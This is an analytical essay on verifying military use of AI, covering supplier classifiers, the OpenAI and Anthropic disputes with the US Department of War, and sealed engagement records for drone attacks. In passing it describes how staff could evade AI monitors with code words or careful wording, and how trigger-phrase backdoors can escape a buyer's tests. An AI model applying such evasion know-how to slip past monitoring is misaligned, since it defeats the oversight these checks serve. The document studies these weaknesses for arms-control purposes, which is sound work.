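The test could be a classifier, a small model that labels each request, similar to the filters that AI companies run on their own services. Scher and Thiergart estimate that classifiers for this purpose would take one or two years to develop. They estimate one to four years for an AI auditor that could investigate more freely and report only a non-sensitive result. The auditor would also have to resist manipulation by the text it reads. Staff could defeat either tool with simple methods such as code words.

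If the two sides don't trust the chip's security features, they could use a separate trusted cluster. The inspectors would provide and operate the computers, while the military would control the room around them, block radio signals and search people for storage devices as they leave. This arrangement is reasonable for a company's training data, but a general staff would probably be less willing to load its war plans onto computers supplied by a rival.

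False alarms would also make forbidden requests harder to detect. If an average request takes 5,000 tokens, the headquarters makes 20,000 requests a day, and a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of them produces about 20 false alarms a day. Ten forbidden requests a day might not stand out on a single day. They would stand out over a month, but only if the inspectors knew the normal rate of false alarms precisely. The inspectors would have to measure that rate on the headquarters' ordinary traffic, and the traffic changes when a crisis begins. The test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues has a similar weakness, since its guarantee holds only while the prompts resemble those used to calibrate it.

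Someone would also have to investigate the alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could first ask for clarification, then run more tests and have the program release more information. As a last resort, they could read the material themselves, which would break confidentiality. Confidential computing therefore works best when the checks find nothing suspicious, because in a disputed case the military still has to choose between revealing its secrets and remaining under suspicion.

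Sometimes even a single yes would reveal too much, for example if the question were whether the headquarters had planned strikes on a particular country that week. The technology seems better suited to questions with harmless answers, such as whether the server ran only the approved model. Even then, the log doesn't record what happens after the model has answered, such as an officer copying the list of bridges into a strike plan on another computer.

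## Conditions set by AI companies on military customers

A rival's inspectors would have to negotiate for any access to a military headquarters' server, but the company that supplies the model already has some access because it trained the model, agreed the contract and sometimes controls software on the server. In 2026 two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to use this position to restrict the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Both objected to mass surveillance of Americans and to autonomous weapons. The department signed an agreement with OpenAI and banned Anthropic from its supply chain.

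### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February 2026 and published the main terms a day later in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It has three "red lines". The department may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. OpenAI relies on four arrangements to protect them:

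- The models run only in the cloud. OpenAI does not install them on edge devices such as drones, and does not supply versions without safety training.
- OpenAI runs its own safety software on the system, including classifiers that it can update.
- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances work alongside the department.
- The contract restricts certain uses, and OpenAI could terminate it if the department broke the terms.

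OpenAI claims this set-up lets it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". The cloud-only rule is the strongest part of the set-up, because a model that runs only in the cloud can't steer a drone once jamming has cut the drone's radio link.

OpenAI claims that fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment, but this is not true in general. A server could pick a target from a drone's video and send back the coordinates without anyone approving the target. Jamming makes this a poor method at the front in Ukraine, but the method would work better against an enemy with little jamming equipment. OpenAI's cloud-only rule also does not stop a headquarters from using the model to propose targets to an officer.

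### What "all lawful purposes" permits

Under the contract, the department may use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law, operational requirements," and established safety protocols. The contract therefore permits any lawful use that another clause doesn't exclude. Lawful uses can include ranking targets for a commander, planning an air strike, and breaking into an enemy's computers. The published wording does not give OpenAI a say in what counts as lawful.

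The clause on weapons is narrower than the red line. It bars using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The department's main policy, Directive 3000.09 of January 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not ban autonomous weapons. International law does not specifically ban them either, because the Geneva talks have not produced a ban.

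The department can also rewrite its own policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. But in the published text, the only date in the passage on weapons is in a sentence about testing them. The phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date, so a lawyer for the department could argue that it means whatever policy is in force at the time.

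On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Compliance with the ban is hard for a classifier to check, because the classifier would have to infer the user's intent from a request.

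### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the department began using a dedicated version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest public account of the events that followed. By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

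In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law does not address. In January, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree.

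Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in a letter dated 3 March. This label lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems.

Anthropic had very little ability to check whether the department respected the two restrictions. Lin calls them "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic could not enforce technically. Claude Gov contained a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. According to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception.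 Anthropic would still have depended on the department to make that call.

### The two rulings

Anthropic sued twice because the department had used two different statutes. According to Anthropic's brief to the appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026), the case there concerns 41 U.S.C. § 4713 and the case in California concerns 10 U.S.C. § 3252.

Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August 2026. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the statute allows.

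Lin's technical findings matter more for verification. Michael had written in the memo justifying the designation that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic had no such back door. Once a model is on the department's systems, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before use.

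These findings rest on statements by Anthropic's own executives, and nobody inspected the systems for the court. They are still fairly credible, because the department had strong reason to contradict them and was well placed to do so, yet its final briefs offered no evidence that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model.

The D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's reasoning that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude that prevent the model from performing tasks". On this reasoning, the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the department considered necessary and covered by the contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the question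 depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

The rulings differ partly because the statutes differ. The statute in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system. The statute in the Washington case covers anyone who may "otherwise manipulate" it, and the court decided that this requires no malice. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the government had by then dropped its claim about altering Claude Gov after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. It also cited tasks that Claude had refused, although Anthropic had later fixed those problems.

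The law firm criticises this reasoning, and the point about updates is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that the department tests every new model first. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, the two judges who later formed the majority had already suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the department's lack of trust in its vendor might be sufficient grounds. The court's concern has some basis, because a buyer's tests can miss behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase, as in the fine-tuning experiment described earlier. The department therefore could not be certain what Anthropic had trained into Claude. Anthropic also could not see how the department used the model.

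The ruling is a problem for any supplier that wants to do more than write conditions into a contract. Refusals trained into a model and classifiers that block requests are useful as checks because they work without the customer's cooperation, but they also fit the court's description of a supply risk. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safety software and can update its classifiers while the department is using the system, which gives it more control over a running model than Anthropic had. By the court's reasoning, the department could probably designate OpenAI a supply risk too, but the statute does not require this, and so far the department has chosen to sign a contract instead.

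### The position in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case against the Department of War (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the panel read a law meant for hostile foreign actors so broadly that it could apply to any government contractor (Adevărul, *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, relaying Reuters). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

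The request still appeared to be pending at the start of December, so the September ruling remains in force. The department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but other federal agencies may use Claude.

On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk and that the department no longer used Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes his complaint that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. The restrictions he describes are much broader than the two in the court record.

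### What a supplier can see

How much a supplier can see depends mainly on who runs the model. In the table below, the first column is based on Lin's findings and the second on OpenAI's own description.

| | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the supplier read prompts? | No | Its classifiers process them, and cleared staff may read some | No |
| Can it block a request? | Only through refusals trained into the model | Also through classifiers | Only through trained refusals, which users can remove |
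| Can it change the system while it is in use? | No | Yes, at least the classifiers | No |
| Can it cut off access? | No | Probably, by ending the cloud service | No |

A supplier's classifier usually scores each request, and sometimes the answer too. If the score is high, the system blocks the request or alerts an employee, who reads it and decides whether the customer has broken the rules. In its announcement, OpenAI gives no error rates and does not explain who reads the alerts or what happens when the department disagrees.

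The classifier processes only the text that reaches the server. Defence contractors build general-purpose models into their own products, so a request may come from another company's program. For example, a request to sort twelve objects in a photograph by type might not show whether the next program will count the objects or attack them. The classifier also usually cannot detect whether a person then approves a strike, and the red line on autonomous weapons depends on that approval.

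Secrecy is a further obstacle. Classified networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so OpenAI's ordinary staff can't monitor them, and employees with clearances aren't allowed to tell their colleagues what they read there. If a cleared researcher thought an officer had crossed a red line, the researcher could probably describe the problem to OpenAI's management only in general terms, and the company would then have to confront its customer using evidence it couldn't publish.

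No supplier sees everything a military does. For example, OpenAI's agreement does not cover the NSA, but the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model by April, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked to the press. He wrote it hours after losing the department's business to a competitor, so his verdict should not count for much. The classifiers do let OpenAI observe and block requests, a power Anthropic did not have. They would probably catch an office that openly used the model to compile files on American citizens. They would be much less likely to catch people who knew about the classifiers and worded their requests to avoid detection, so "independently verify" overstates what the classifiers can do.

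### When the customer changes supplier

A supplier that discovers a violation can end the contract, but it then loses its already limited view of how the customer uses AI, and the customer loses a few months while it switches to another supplier. In June 2026, according to the government technology site MeriTalk, Michael said that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic, and that OpenAI's models and Google's Gemini were going onto classified networks with minimal disruption. He had an interest in making the move sound easy, but the speed is plausible because much of the software around a language model can be adjusted to work with a rival's model.

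The department also kept using Claude while phasing it out. Trump's order allowed six months for this and threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. CNBC reported that Claude supported operations in the war against Iran even after the department's negotiations with Anthropic had collapsed. Anthropic could not have switched off the models that the department already had.

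A cloud supplier has more leverage because it could cut off its customer at once, but that also gives a military a good reason not to depend on it. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer ask whether a cloud company that threatens to suspend service over unpaid bills would now also count as a supply chain risk.

Competition weakens a supplier's conditions even if nobody breaks them. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns. If several companies can do the same job, the one with the least restrictive conditions has an advantage. OpenAI asked the department to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company. Common terms would reduce the problem, but Hegseth's order to include "any lawful use" in all contracts could rule them out.

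The military doesn't need a supplier's permission to use an open-weight model. This applies even to OpenAI's technology. EdgeRunner AI's military model is based on one of OpenAI's open-weight models and runs on a laptop, where OpenAI has no classifier.

### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is about democratic accountability. Voters can replace a president and Congress can change the law, but neither chose Anthropic's management. Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief and the people he appoints. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

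Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, also makes a practical argument, that commanders can't base plans on a tool that may refuse a lawful order, and can't call a company for an exception during an attack. He writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a supplier becoming essential to a mission and then reserving control over lawful uses.

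This is a strong argument against letting a company approve individual operations. Amodei largely conceded it on 26 February, when he said that the department makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. The remaining dispute was over whether a company may sell a model with conditions that the buyer knows in advance.

Anthropic's two restrictions should be judged differently. The restriction on autonomous warfare was mostly a judgement about reliability, and a manufacturer is usually well placed to know what its product cannot safely do. The restriction on surveillance was more political. If the law has not kept up with AI, that is primarily a matter for Congress, so the government has a stronger argument against this restriction when it says a company should not settle the issue by contract.

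The government could have dealt with either restriction without the measures it took. Lin pointed out that the department is free to choose another supplier, which would have been enough to stop Anthropic from limiting the department's operations. The restrictions had also been in place for two years, during which the department's own counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance. The government replied that the failed negotiations gave it new reasons for concern, and the appeals court accepted this.

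Even if elected authorities should set the limits, someone other than the military has to check whether it keeps to them. The department writes its own policy, interprets the phrase "all lawful purposes" and holds most of the records. Unless Congress, the courts or an inspector general examines those records, only the department checks its own compliance.

### Why a rival state would not rely on the supplier

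If OpenAI's checks worked perfectly and it announced that nobody had crossed a red line, that would reassure OpenAI, and perhaps its employees and the American public. The Chinese government would have little reason to believe the announcement, because OpenAI is subject to American law, earns money from the department, and has cleared staff who are not allowed to reveal what they saw. In February 2026 Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The US government would likewise be unlikely to accept DeepSeek's word about what the Chinese army does with its models.

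The announcement would also cover only one supplier's models, and the department could use another supplier's for the forbidden work. The red lines are promises between a company and its customer, so the two can change them without consulting anyone abroad. OpenAI and the department tightened their terms within days of announcing them, and they could loosen them just as quickly.

For states to accept a supplier's checks as evidence about each other, foreign inspectors would need their own access to the classifiers and logs, which would raise the same secrecy problem as at the headquarters. A rival can learn more from the lawsuits, where the court record shows that the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose and that the monitor inside Claude Gov could not block a request. The record does not show what the department did with Claude, and it exists only because an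 American company could sue its own country's military.

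## Checking that a human controls a weapon

A supplier's classifier usually can't detect whether a person approves a strike. Evidence of that has to come from the weapon, its control station or the place it hit.

Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, explain why inspecting a weapon is not enough to show that a human controls it. Both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, an association of academics that wants a ban on autonomous weapons. Inspectors could check a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles by looking for armed vehicles with no room for a person. A ban on autonomous weapons alone is harder to check, because the same vehicle can attack under remote control or by itself, depending on its software. If a drone can already find, track and rank targets and only waits for a "go" signal, changing one setting may make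 it autonomous.

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian forces used such a setting near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. They reportedly switched drones to "Terminator mode", and the drones then killed Russian soldiers without human oversight.

Gubrud and Altmann consider it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software has no autonomous option. Armed forces would not let inspectors read the code. Even if they did, the owner could upload a different version soon after the inspectors left, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*.

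Nuclear inspectors could sometimes tell banned weapons from permitted ones by physical measurement. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give an example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors distinguished them by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable physical test.

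Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, therefore proposes that states show that a person ordered each attack, rather than that their weapons can't attack by themselves.

### Sealing a record of each attack

Suppose a pilot at a control station is flying an armed drone. He sees a truck on his screen, marks it and orders the drone to fire a missile. In Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, the attack leaves a sealed engagement record, which the military keeps and inspectors can check later. It works as follows:

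1. The control station records what the pilot sees and does, including the drone's video, the commands he enters and a camera view of his hands on the controls. The record also identifies the pilot and the responsible commander, for example through physical keys without which the weapon does not work.
2. When the pilot gives the order, a program takes the data from just before and during the order and computes a hash.
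3. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are public, stores the hash with the time of the order. Gubrud and Altmann call the two together a "use of force identifier".
4. The control station sends the identifier to a second glass box on the drone. This box also detects the launch and stores its time, along with a hash of the drone's own data.
5. Inspectors from a treaty organisation visit periodically, copy the identifiers and check that the boxes work.
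6. If there is good reason to suspect an attack, the organisation asks for its record and hashes what it receives. If the new hash matches the stored one, nobody has altered the record since the glass box stored its hash.

The hash takes up almost no space. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) notes that SHA-256, a common hash function, reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. Nobody can reconstruct the text from those characters.

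Rivals may not trust each other's hash functions. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) mentions that Russia may prefer its own standard to the American SHA-256. A hash combiner solves this by using both functions, and the result is secure as long as at least one of them is.

The times are also evidence, because the order has to come before the launch. The drone can have the identifier only if it was in contact with that control station.

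Altmann's 2024 version is more specific about when inspectors would open the records. They would wait until a record no longer had military value, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. They could choose attacks at random or challenge suspicious ones, such as those where a weapon reacted too fast for a human or a swarm split into more independent groups than the army could plausibly have operators for. Inspectors could download the hashes from a national server instead of visiting every control station.

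Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible because armed forces already record their remote-controlled attacks. This argument is more convincing for a large drone that costs millions than for a disposable one with a $70 vision module.

Inspectors can't read a drone's glass box afterwards if the drone destroys itself in the attack, as most small attack drones in Ukraine do. Altmann suggests that such a drone send its data to the control station before impact, and that the station compute and store both hashes. The scheme then loses its second, separate source of evidence.

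A matching hash also doesn't prove that the record was accurate when the program hashed it. A military could let software pick the target and have a soldier press the button on camera. Gubrud and Altmann accept that proving a particular person gave an order is difficult, and aim for a record that is hard to forge. Altmann adds that researchers still have to systematically study ways of cheating. Hashing and recording are in everyday use, but the scheme as a whole was still an untested concept when he wrote in 2024.

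### How many records to open

Gubrud suggests that inspectors could open a quota of records at random. The quota can be fairly small. If 5 per cent of the recorded attacks lacked human control, the probability that 60 randomly chosen records include none of them is

(1 − 0.05)^60 ≈ 0.046

so the inspectors have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This holds whether the military has recorded 10,000 attacks or a million. Rarer violations take more work. For the same 95 per cent chance, inspectors have to open about 300 records if 1 per cent of attacks lacked human control, and about 3,000 if one in 1,000 did.

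The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they open its record. If they recognise only half of violations, checking 60 records gives them a 78 per cent chance of finding one, and they need almost 120 records for a 95 per cent chance. The organisation also has to choose the records from its own list of identifiers, so that the military can't leave out those it wants to hide.

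Unrecorded attacks are a much larger problem. Suppose a military carries out 10,000 attacks under human control and records them all, but also carries out 500 attacks with autonomous drones and records none of them. Inspectors could check all 10,000 records without finding a violation, even though nearly 5 per cent of the attacks were autonomous.

Baker and colleagues describe a similar gap in checks on AI chips. A chip can sign an authentic certificate for each job, but the operator might delete some certificates or never produce them. They think that secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, might prevent this. The equivalent for a drone would be a firing mechanism that works only after the glass box has stored an identifier. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states might want to prove to each other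 that their drones require a human in the loop.

This kind of lock would help only with drones that have one. Gubrud and Altmann would require states to register every remotely operated weapon, but a workshop could build drones and not report them. Kallenborn (2025) writes in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that Ukraine and Russia have built and fielded more than a million drones. He also notes that hobbyists have made paintball guns that choose targets and fire by themselves, so building a simple autonomous weapon doesn't require a large programme that others would notice.

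### Looking for attacks without a record

To find unrecorded attacks, inspectors need a list of attacks that doesn't come from the military. If that list were complete and they asked for the records of 60 attacks picked from it at random, they would again have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 500 autonomous attacks, and this time the missing record would be the evidence.

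War produces a lot of material for such a list. Slugger O'Toole's *Why a treaty on killer robots would not stop human safaris* (2026) calls drone warfare the most thoroughly self-documenting form of killing so far. A Commission of Inquiry based much of its case about drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine on more than 300 videos and over 600 Telegram posts, many of which the perpetrators had uploaded. But people choose what they upload, so this is not a random sample, and a military that wanted to hide its autonomous attacks would not publish videos of them.

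Inspectors would then have to establish whose drone it was and roughly when it struck. The military could answer that the drone belonged to someone else, or that shelling had destroyed the record. A treaty would need a rule for lost records, because otherwise any violator could claim that its records were lost.

Wreckage can help with the first answer and sometimes shows how the drone worked. Kallenborn recommends examining flight logs, images, components and software from drones that crashed or were shot down. He considers a missing receiver strong evidence that a drone operated autonomously, and a missing AI chip strong evidence that it did not. Both clues seem weaker than that, because a drone without a receiver may simply have flown to stored coordinates, and a drone without an AI chip could have run AI software on an ordinary microcomputer.

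This kind of inspection needs no permission from the other side. Under a treaty, investigators would probably learn less than they did from the unencrypted module in Zaporizhzhia, because a military that wanted to cheat would encrypt its software or have the drone destroy it. Drones that attack successfully are also likely to leave less to examine than drones that crash.

### Inspecting parts of the weapon

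Mittelsteadt, who wrote his report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, thinks inspectors need to examine only the parts of a weapon's software that control functions reserved for humans. He calls these parts verification zones. The rest, which he calls quarantine zones, would stay secret, and inspectors would have to assume that they contain AI.

On a drone that fires missiles, for example, inspectors could examine the weapon-release system but not the fuel system. They would trace where the release system gets its instructions. If any instructions can come from a part they can't examine, AI could be giving them. To rule this out, engineers could wire the release system separately from that part or add a checkpoint, a short program that accepts instructions only from approved sources. The checkpoint might let an AI send target coordinates but reject its command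 to fire.

This is a sensible way to reduce what a military has to reveal, but it has two weaknesses. First, if the checkpoint accepts coordinates from an AI, the AI may still have selected the target. Second, many small drones have no separate weapon to release. They explode on impact, so the steering determines the target, and the verification zone would have to include much of the software the military most wants to hide. Mittelsteadt himself expects that many existing weapons would need substantial redesign.

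Inspectors could check whether an AI chip is connected to the weapon-release system without examining any software. Mittelsteadt suggests this as a first check, before more intrusive ones. It would work best for large drones that need fast processing, since ordinary processors may be enough for small ones, as he concedes. Finding a chip doesn't prove much either, as the Jetson Orin modules in Ukraine show.

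After an inspection, inspectors could keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a hash of the code on later visits. Mittelsteadt also imagines a device that would send them a new hash at intervals. As with model weights, a changed hash would not show whether the change was a violation. If the approved code contained both modes and stored the choice in a separate settings file, someone could switch to autonomous attack without changing the hash.

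Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, warn that continuous monitoring could itself be dangerous. If a military improved its software on the eve of a conflict, the resulting alert could lead rivals to assume it was breaking the treaty. They suggest that engineers could instead put the permitted code in read-only memory, so that changing the software would require changing the hardware. That would slow down cheating, but it would also slow down fixes for faults that endangered civilians.

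Mittelsteadt also proposes measuring the weak electromagnetic signals that electronics give off while running code, known as Van Eck radiation. A sensor on the drone would be trained to recognise the normal pattern of these signals and report any deviation. It wouldn't need to read the code, and a complex system's signals are usually too jumbled to reveal it. In research funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, a nearly identical method detected malicious software more than 99 per cent of the time.

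That result is encouraging, but the sensor for weapons is still theoretical. Power lines, radar jammers and ageing circuits can all change the signals, so a drone near the front might set off alarms for reasons unrelated to its software. Mittelsteadt also doesn't give a false-alarm rate to go with the 99 per cent detection rate.

### Limiting what anyone can see

Lamberth and Scharre write that states could avoid the software problem by limiting features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as a weapon's size, weight, power, endurance or payload. States worried about swarms of small drones that attack people could ban all small armed drones, including those under human control. Several Cold War treaties similarly banned or limited whole classes of missiles, because inspectors would have found it harder to check that certain missiles carried no nuclear warheads.

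A ban on a whole class of weapons has excellent coverage, at least for the weapons inspectors find, but like a cap on training, it also rules out uses that would otherwise be permitted. Lamberth and Scharre also find that complete bans have generally survived war better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances.

States would probably not accept a ban on small armed drones. Altmann would prefer to ban all armed uncrewed vehicles, but writes that around 40 countries already have armed drones and won't give them up soon. Russia and Ukraine now depend on small drones. A drone's payload is also less visible than a missile's was, since soldiers can attach a grenade to a civilian drone in the field.

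States could also regulate behaviour that others can observe. Lamberth and Scharre give the example of a rule for how autonomous warships should act near other vessels, whatever algorithm they use. Such a rule could prevent accidents in peacetime, when ships meet and watch each other. Rules of this kind are less useful for checking whether a human selected a target, because a human and a machine may attack the same tank in the same way.

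| Method | What it shows | Intrusiveness | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed engagement records | That the military hasn't changed the record of an attack | Moderate; high when inspectors open a record | Only the underlying technology |
| Wreckage | Components, and sometimes software | None for the owner, who need not consent | Yes, in Ukraine |
| Verification zones | Where the weapon gets its instructions | High, though lower than for reading all the code | Still a proposal |
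| AI-chip inspection | Whether the weapon contains specialised hardware | Moderate | Only on wreckage |
| Hashing approved code | Whether the code has changed | Low after the first inspection | Common for other software |
| Electronic emissions | Whether the device behaves unusually | Moderate, since the sensor stays on the weapon | In malware research |
| Limits on size and payload | Whether a weapon belongs to a banned class | Low to moderate | Yes, for missiles |

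### When jamming cuts the link

The sealed record depends on contact between the drone and its control station, and jamming cuts that contact. For drones that fly only the last stretch alone, a record could cover the pilot's choice of target if the drone received its identifier at that moment. The record would not show whether the software then followed the right vehicle, because a drone that destroys itself can't send its last images through a jammed link.

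If jamming starts before the pilot has chosen a target, Gubrud and Altmann say that an operator who doesn't have positive control of the weapon must refuse to use it, and a commander without enough information must hold fire. Neither may blame the technology for a mistake. This strictness keeps the rule clear, but it requires soldiers to give up attacks when autonomy would help them most.

They allow an exception for some defensive weapons, such as systems that shoot down missiles heading for a ship with people on board. These may fire automatically under human supervision if there is no time for a human decision, but never at people. If there is time, the system has to wait for the operator as long as safety permits. Inspectors could use the recorded times to judge whether it waited long enough.

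The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* argues that commanders should decide which certified systems may operate with how much autonomy, in which mapped areas and for how long. This would replace human control of each attack, which requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare. The scale of the fighting makes this approach appealing. Ukraine's drone commander describes a zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front where movement is close to suicidal.

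Such a decision would be much easier to record. A military could deposit a hash of the map and the approved software before launch, and inspectors could later compare the map with the place of impact. But this would verify a weaker promise, because a person would have chosen only the area and the type of system. The machine would still choose the individual target, which Gubrud and Altmann want to prohibit.

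### Why a state might stop cooperating

Restraint in war depends heavily on what the enemy does. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Even an accident can end restraint. In August 1940, German bombers went off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in response, and restraint in bombing cities collapsed.

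Because of the delay in opening records, inspectors may discover a violation too late. Mittelsteadt quotes the former American official Paul Nitze, who wanted verification to expose any militarily significant violation in time to respond effectively. If inspectors open the records after several months, a violator may already have benefited, and an enemy that suspects a violation may have retaliated without waiting for proof. Opening them sooner would give inspectors fresher evidence but increase the risk of revealing tactics.

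Even the hashes may give a thief useful intelligence, although Gubrud and Altmann write that anyone who stole the database would find none. Each identifier includes a time. If the military lodged identifiers promptly, a thief who knew which control station they came from could see how often it attacked. The military could reduce this risk by reporting less often, but that would also give it more time to interfere with the boxes.

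Gubrud responds to doubts about cheating by arguing that inspectors don't have to detect every violation. Investigations of suspicious attacks, random checks, visits to bases and national intelligence would together create a risk of detection that outweighs "uncertain and hypothetical military benefits". This argument is weaker now than it was in 2014 because the benefits of autonomy under jamming are no longer hypothetical. A state fighting for survival may also care more about losing ground today than about a later investigation.

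The threat of exposure also works only if exposure has consequences. Slugger O'Toole argues that the war in Ukraine lacks enforcement, not evidence or applicable law. The attacks on civilians around Kherson also show that human control does not guarantee lawful conduct. If a pilot deliberately hunted a civilian, an accurate record would show compliance with the rule on human control, but it would also be evidence of a war crime, so his government would have a strong reason to get rid of it.

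Altmann considers political will the main obstacle, and the signs since he wrote have mostly been bad. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 describes future AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution". AMC Insights (2026), from the Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden, is less pessimistic. It finds that the most durable verification regimes arose when adversaries had everything to lose from undetected cheating and no other way to discover it, and suggests that military AI may be approaching a similar point. That is plausible for AI in nuclear command, but an individual drone attack seems unlikely to create the same urgency.

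As a modest first step before any treaty exists, Altmann suggests that states voluntarily record attacks and give hashes of the records to an intermediary that both sides trust. A state accused of an autonomous attack could release its record, and the intermediary could confirm that it was authentic. This would cost little, and a state that keeps humans in control would gain from taking part. A state with something to hide would not release its record.

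### When approval is a formality

An authentic and complete record can still be weak evidence of whether a human made the decision. In a decision-support system, software might propose a building as a target and an officer might click "approve". The record will show if he clicked after two seconds, and will probably show if he studied the evidence for ten minutes. But if he waited a minute without looking at the evidence properly, inspectors couldn't distinguish his approval from a careful one.

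A large number of targets makes this more likely. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine Operational Realities from Ukraine's Frontline* reports that cheap drones and AI target identification have cut the time from detecting a target to attacking it from days to minutes. An officer who receives 480 proposals in an eight-hour shift has one minute for each. Inspectors would miss this in a single record, but they would see it in the approval times for a whole shift, without needing any secret video.

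Gubrud and Altmann criticise the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons for not explaining what it means for an operator to "select" a target. If the system has found only one possible target, it is unclear whether an operator who says "Go" has selected it. They propose that the operator confirm the target with an unmistakable action if there is any ambiguity, and then start the attack with another. Two actions are easier to verify than one, but a tired operator can perform both without thinking.

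Their standard for commanders goes much further. The commander must have enough information to distinguish combatants from civilians and to weigh the expected harm "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Without this information, the commander must hold fire. Under this rule, an officer could not approve a strike on a building just because software had ranked it first. He would need the original images or messages and enough time to judge them.

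This answers the objection in principle, and the record, which contains what the operator saw, could help to enforce it. If the screen showed only a coordinate and a score, the approval clearly failed the standard. But the rule would take away much of the speed that makes these systems attractive. It may also be impractical when a target comes from thousands of hours of video, because software has to select the few minutes that a human will watch, and a strict reading of the rule would forbid even that selection.

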